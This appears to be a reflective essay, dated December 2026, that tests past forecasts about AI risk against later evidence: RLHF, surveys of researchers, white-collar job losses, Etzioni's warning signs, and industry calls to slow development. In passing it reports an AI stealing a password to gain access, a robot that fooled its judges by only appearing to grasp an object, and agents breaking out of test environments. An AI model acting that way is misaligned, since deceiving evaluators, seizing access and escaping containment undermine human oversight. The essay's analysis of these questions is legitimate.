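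The 2023 survey asked researchers how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that only one trait had a median answer below 50%: taking actions to attain power. Whether stealing a password counts as attaining power is debatable, but the theft is at least a small example of gaining access in order to do something else, and it happened seventeen years before 2043.

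All of this evidence concerns systems that people could still stop and retrain. The tests do not show whether a much more capable system would behave the same way, or whether the same corrections would work on it.

### Whether early safety work was useful

Ng said in 2015 that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Two years later, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind found a way. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), addressed a problem Russell often raises, that people are bad at writing down what they want. Shane Legg, a co-author, was on Scott Alexander's list of worried researchers.

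Their method trains a machine from people's choices instead of a written objective. A person watches two short clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people will prefer, and the machine trains to get high scores from that program. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

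OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues had people compare written answers instead of video clips. Human judges preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, and other companies adopted the method for their assistants.

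The claim that nobody could do useful work yet was wrong, at least about the systems of the following ten years. The researchers worked on a small version of the problem without needing to know what a superintelligent machine would look like, and the result applied to systems that did not exist when they began.

The method teaches a machine to produce what people approve of, and people can approve of the wrong thing. OpenAI's own 2017 announcement described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it were grasping. This fault could get much worse with a machine cleverer than its judges. The early work therefore solved a real problem without clearly solving the one that worried Bostrom.

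The method also sped up AI development. Training on human preferences turned language models that tended to ramble into ones that do what customers ask, and the success of ChatGPT drew enormous sums into the field. If faster progress leaves less time for safety, the best-known success of safety research may have increased the danger. Christiano replied in 2023 that simpler techniques could have produced much of the same commercial benefit, and that researchers need basic methods before they can attempt harder ones. Both points are plausible, but nobody can test what would have happened without the paper. The objection that the work sped up AI does not support the original dismissal, because work with no effect could not have done so.

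### Ng's rival worry about jobs

Ng wanted people to worry about unemployment instead of killer robots. His forecast now has some support. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic could also explain part of it.

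In 2015, Ng's example of workers whose jobs AI threatened was America's 3.5 million truck drivers. If AI is responsible for the missing jobs, it affected office workers first, through language models. Hong and colleagues also think that AI's effect on the economy has grown more slowly than its test scores suggest, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that is two-thirds right. It is fair to say that Ng identified a real problem early but was wrong about who would face it first.

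He was also wrong to treat the two worries as competing. Improvements in AI's general ability may be keeping graduates from getting their first jobs, and the same improvements make people think superintelligence is closer, so evidence for his worry is partly evidence for the other.

### What researchers have said since 2022

The 2023 survey repeated many of the questions from 2016, so it is possible to see how opinion changed.

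| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad one, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Russell's problem is very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 54% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | About half | 70% |

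Researchers moved towards the views of those who had warned of the risk on dates and on the importance of the problem, but not on its probability. Nearly all the movement on dates came between the 2022 survey, which still gave 2060, and the 2023 survey. The share who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38% between the same two surveys, despite the release of ChatGPT in the interval. Most respondents still did not think Russell's problem more valuable to work on at present than other problems. Many also held views similar to those of Brooks and Ng, with 55% saying that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

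The survey has well-informed critics. Tom Dietterich, the AAAI president who signed the 2015 open letter, was one of about 20,000 researchers Grace's team invited, but he refused to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions reflected the perspective of people who already feared extinction, and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics noted that the survey's organisers had received money from groups that campaign about existential risk.

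Dietterich's point about assumptions is sound for the question behind the 5% figure. It does not apply to three other questions, which asked directly for the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment without telling respondents to assume such machines. The median answers to those were 5% or 10%, no lower than the original figure. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because a researcher can answer "5%" without ever having considered a mechanism, and Dietterich doubts that most respondents did a careful analysis. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation, suspected that busy senior people would not respond. She may be right, but among those who did, seniority made little difference to this answer.

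Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people with a record of accurate forecasting gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI specialists. Those forecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, so it is hard to know how much their skill helps with such a long-range forecast.

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, thought that asking researchers for probabilities hid the variety of their opinions. In June and July 2024 they asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers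 its title with "Our survey suggests not".

That conclusion goes too far. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about fraud. The question measured what came first to mind, so the 3% is compatible with the 5%. Karanam acknowledges that another 4% named the alignment and control of AI. The survey is good evidence that existential risk does not dominate researchers' thinking, and that newspapers that suggest it does are mistaken. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

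The response rate was 7.6%, so both surveys include only a minority of the people invited. Both are also getting old. University College London's researchers asked their questions before reasoning models arrived (Tech Brew, 2025), and both surveys predate AI agents breaking into other companies' systems and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The warners' own forecasts

Musk has the worst record of the well-known people who warned about AI. He wrote in November 2014, in a comment on the website Edge that he soon deleted, that the risk of something seriously dangerous happening was in the "five year timeframe. 10 years at most." By November 2019 the best language models could write a few convincing paragraphs, and by November 2024 no AI system had, on its own, done anything that most people would call seriously dangerous. He told the New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly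 smarter than humans in less than five years, and by July 2025 it was not. Researchers who said in 2014 that he was exaggerating how soon AI would become dangerous were right.

Shane Legg did far better. In a 2011 blog post he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his estimates. This sounded wild at the time, and the researchers in the 2016 survey put a more demanding milestone at 2061. In December 2026 people disagree about whether human-level AI has just arrived or is still a little way off, so Legg's forecast was about as accurate as a fifteen-year forecast can be. This does not mean he is right about the danger, because predicting a technology and predicting its consequences are different skills, as Brooks's mixed record also suggests.

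Russell answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. The 25 years end in 2041, so he may yet be right, but most of the sceptics gave the same answer and he deserves no more credit for it than they do. Muehlhauser, Bostrom and Hinton also expected a long wait for human-level AI, so being worried about the risk had little to do with being right about the date.

Part of Bostrom's account has also not come true so far. He thought one project might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. In 2026 several companies have models of similar strength and overtake one another every few months. His paperclip machine pursues an instruction to absurd lengths, whereas the first widely capable systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing and usually grasp what people mean. Ng made this point to the Senate, and it deserves some weight. But Bostrom was mainly describing what happens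 after human-level AI, and that part of his account is only now becoming testable.

### Etzioni's four warning signs

Etzioni proposed a more useful test than any of these forecasts. In a February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, he listed four "canaries" that would show superintelligence was near. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”*, a forum post from the same year, reproduces the article with a critic's comments.

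| Warning sign | What Etzioni required | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that set their own learning problems | Choosing and framing a problem, setting targets and collecting data without human help | Partly met |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at a human level | Partly met |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications, consulting colleagues | Partly met |
| A limited Turing test | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Met |

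AI passed the conversation test first. Etzioni had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa could not answer, and he wrote that AI that could not work out what "it" meant was hardly about to take over the world. One reader replied that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had already raised the best score on such puzzles from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. By October 2020 Etzioni was discussing the abilities of its successor, GPT-3, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* By the end of 2022, less than three years after Etzioni's article, ChatGPT could hold a substantive conversation about almost anything.

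Machines' ability to frame problems for themselves is harder to judge, but Etzioni's 2020 statement that they did not even remotely have it is at least doubtful today. In 2026 Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would need no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about public projects that had not yet gone out to bid, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick stopped it before it could find a customer. Hong and colleagues found that models suggest promising research directions but have trouble turning them into workable experiments.

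Cars and doctors are in between. Driverless taxis carry passengers but still need remote staff when they get stuck, so by a strict standard this is not human-level driving. In medicine, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tao Tu and colleagues, 2025) reported that a Google system diagnosed more accurately than family doctors in typed consultations with actors playing patients. Specialists also rated it higher on most other measures. These consultations are a good test of interviewing patients, which Etzioni thought machines were far from managing, but they leave out physical examinations and much of the rest of a doctor's job.

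One of the four signs has clearly appeared, and the other three have partly appeared. Etzioni quoted Ng's comparison with Mars and added, "Until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct." By that standard, Ng's comparison has not been entirely correct since around the end of 2022.

Etzioni also promised that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design robust off-switches and decide on red lines. His critic thought this contradicted the rest of the article, since the canaries were supposed to show that human-level AI was close, and anyone who waits for them has less time left to prepare. Four years after the first canary collapsed, companies have off-switches that work on today's models, but agents still broke out of their test environments in 2026. The critic's objection looks stronger than it did in 2020, though this does not yet prove that the time was too short.

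A list of warning signs can fail if nobody thought to include the important one. Mathematics was not on the list, but Williams asks in the subtitle of an article about the Riemann hypothesis whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The people who run AI companies now warn of the risk too. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps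 build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

In 2015 Popular Science argued that the public should relax because the people who build AI were not worried. Several of the most prominent builders now say they are worried, so anyone who found that argument convincing should be alarmed. But the argument was weak in 2015, and it is no stronger as a reason for alarm.

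These men have not changed their minds either. Musk and Hassabis signed the 2015 open letter, and Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement. Their 2026 call shows that they think the danger is closer, which matters, but it does not add four converts to the warners' side.

Their interests are also mixed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already ahead. Costly testing requirements could do that. But a company makes a real sacrifice when it delays its own product, and one that only wanted to keep rivals out would have little reason to go first. The sacrifice so far is modest. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

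AI researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress when Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2023. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster progress, and 27% chose the pace at the time. Nobody has asked them that question on the same scale since the events of 2026.
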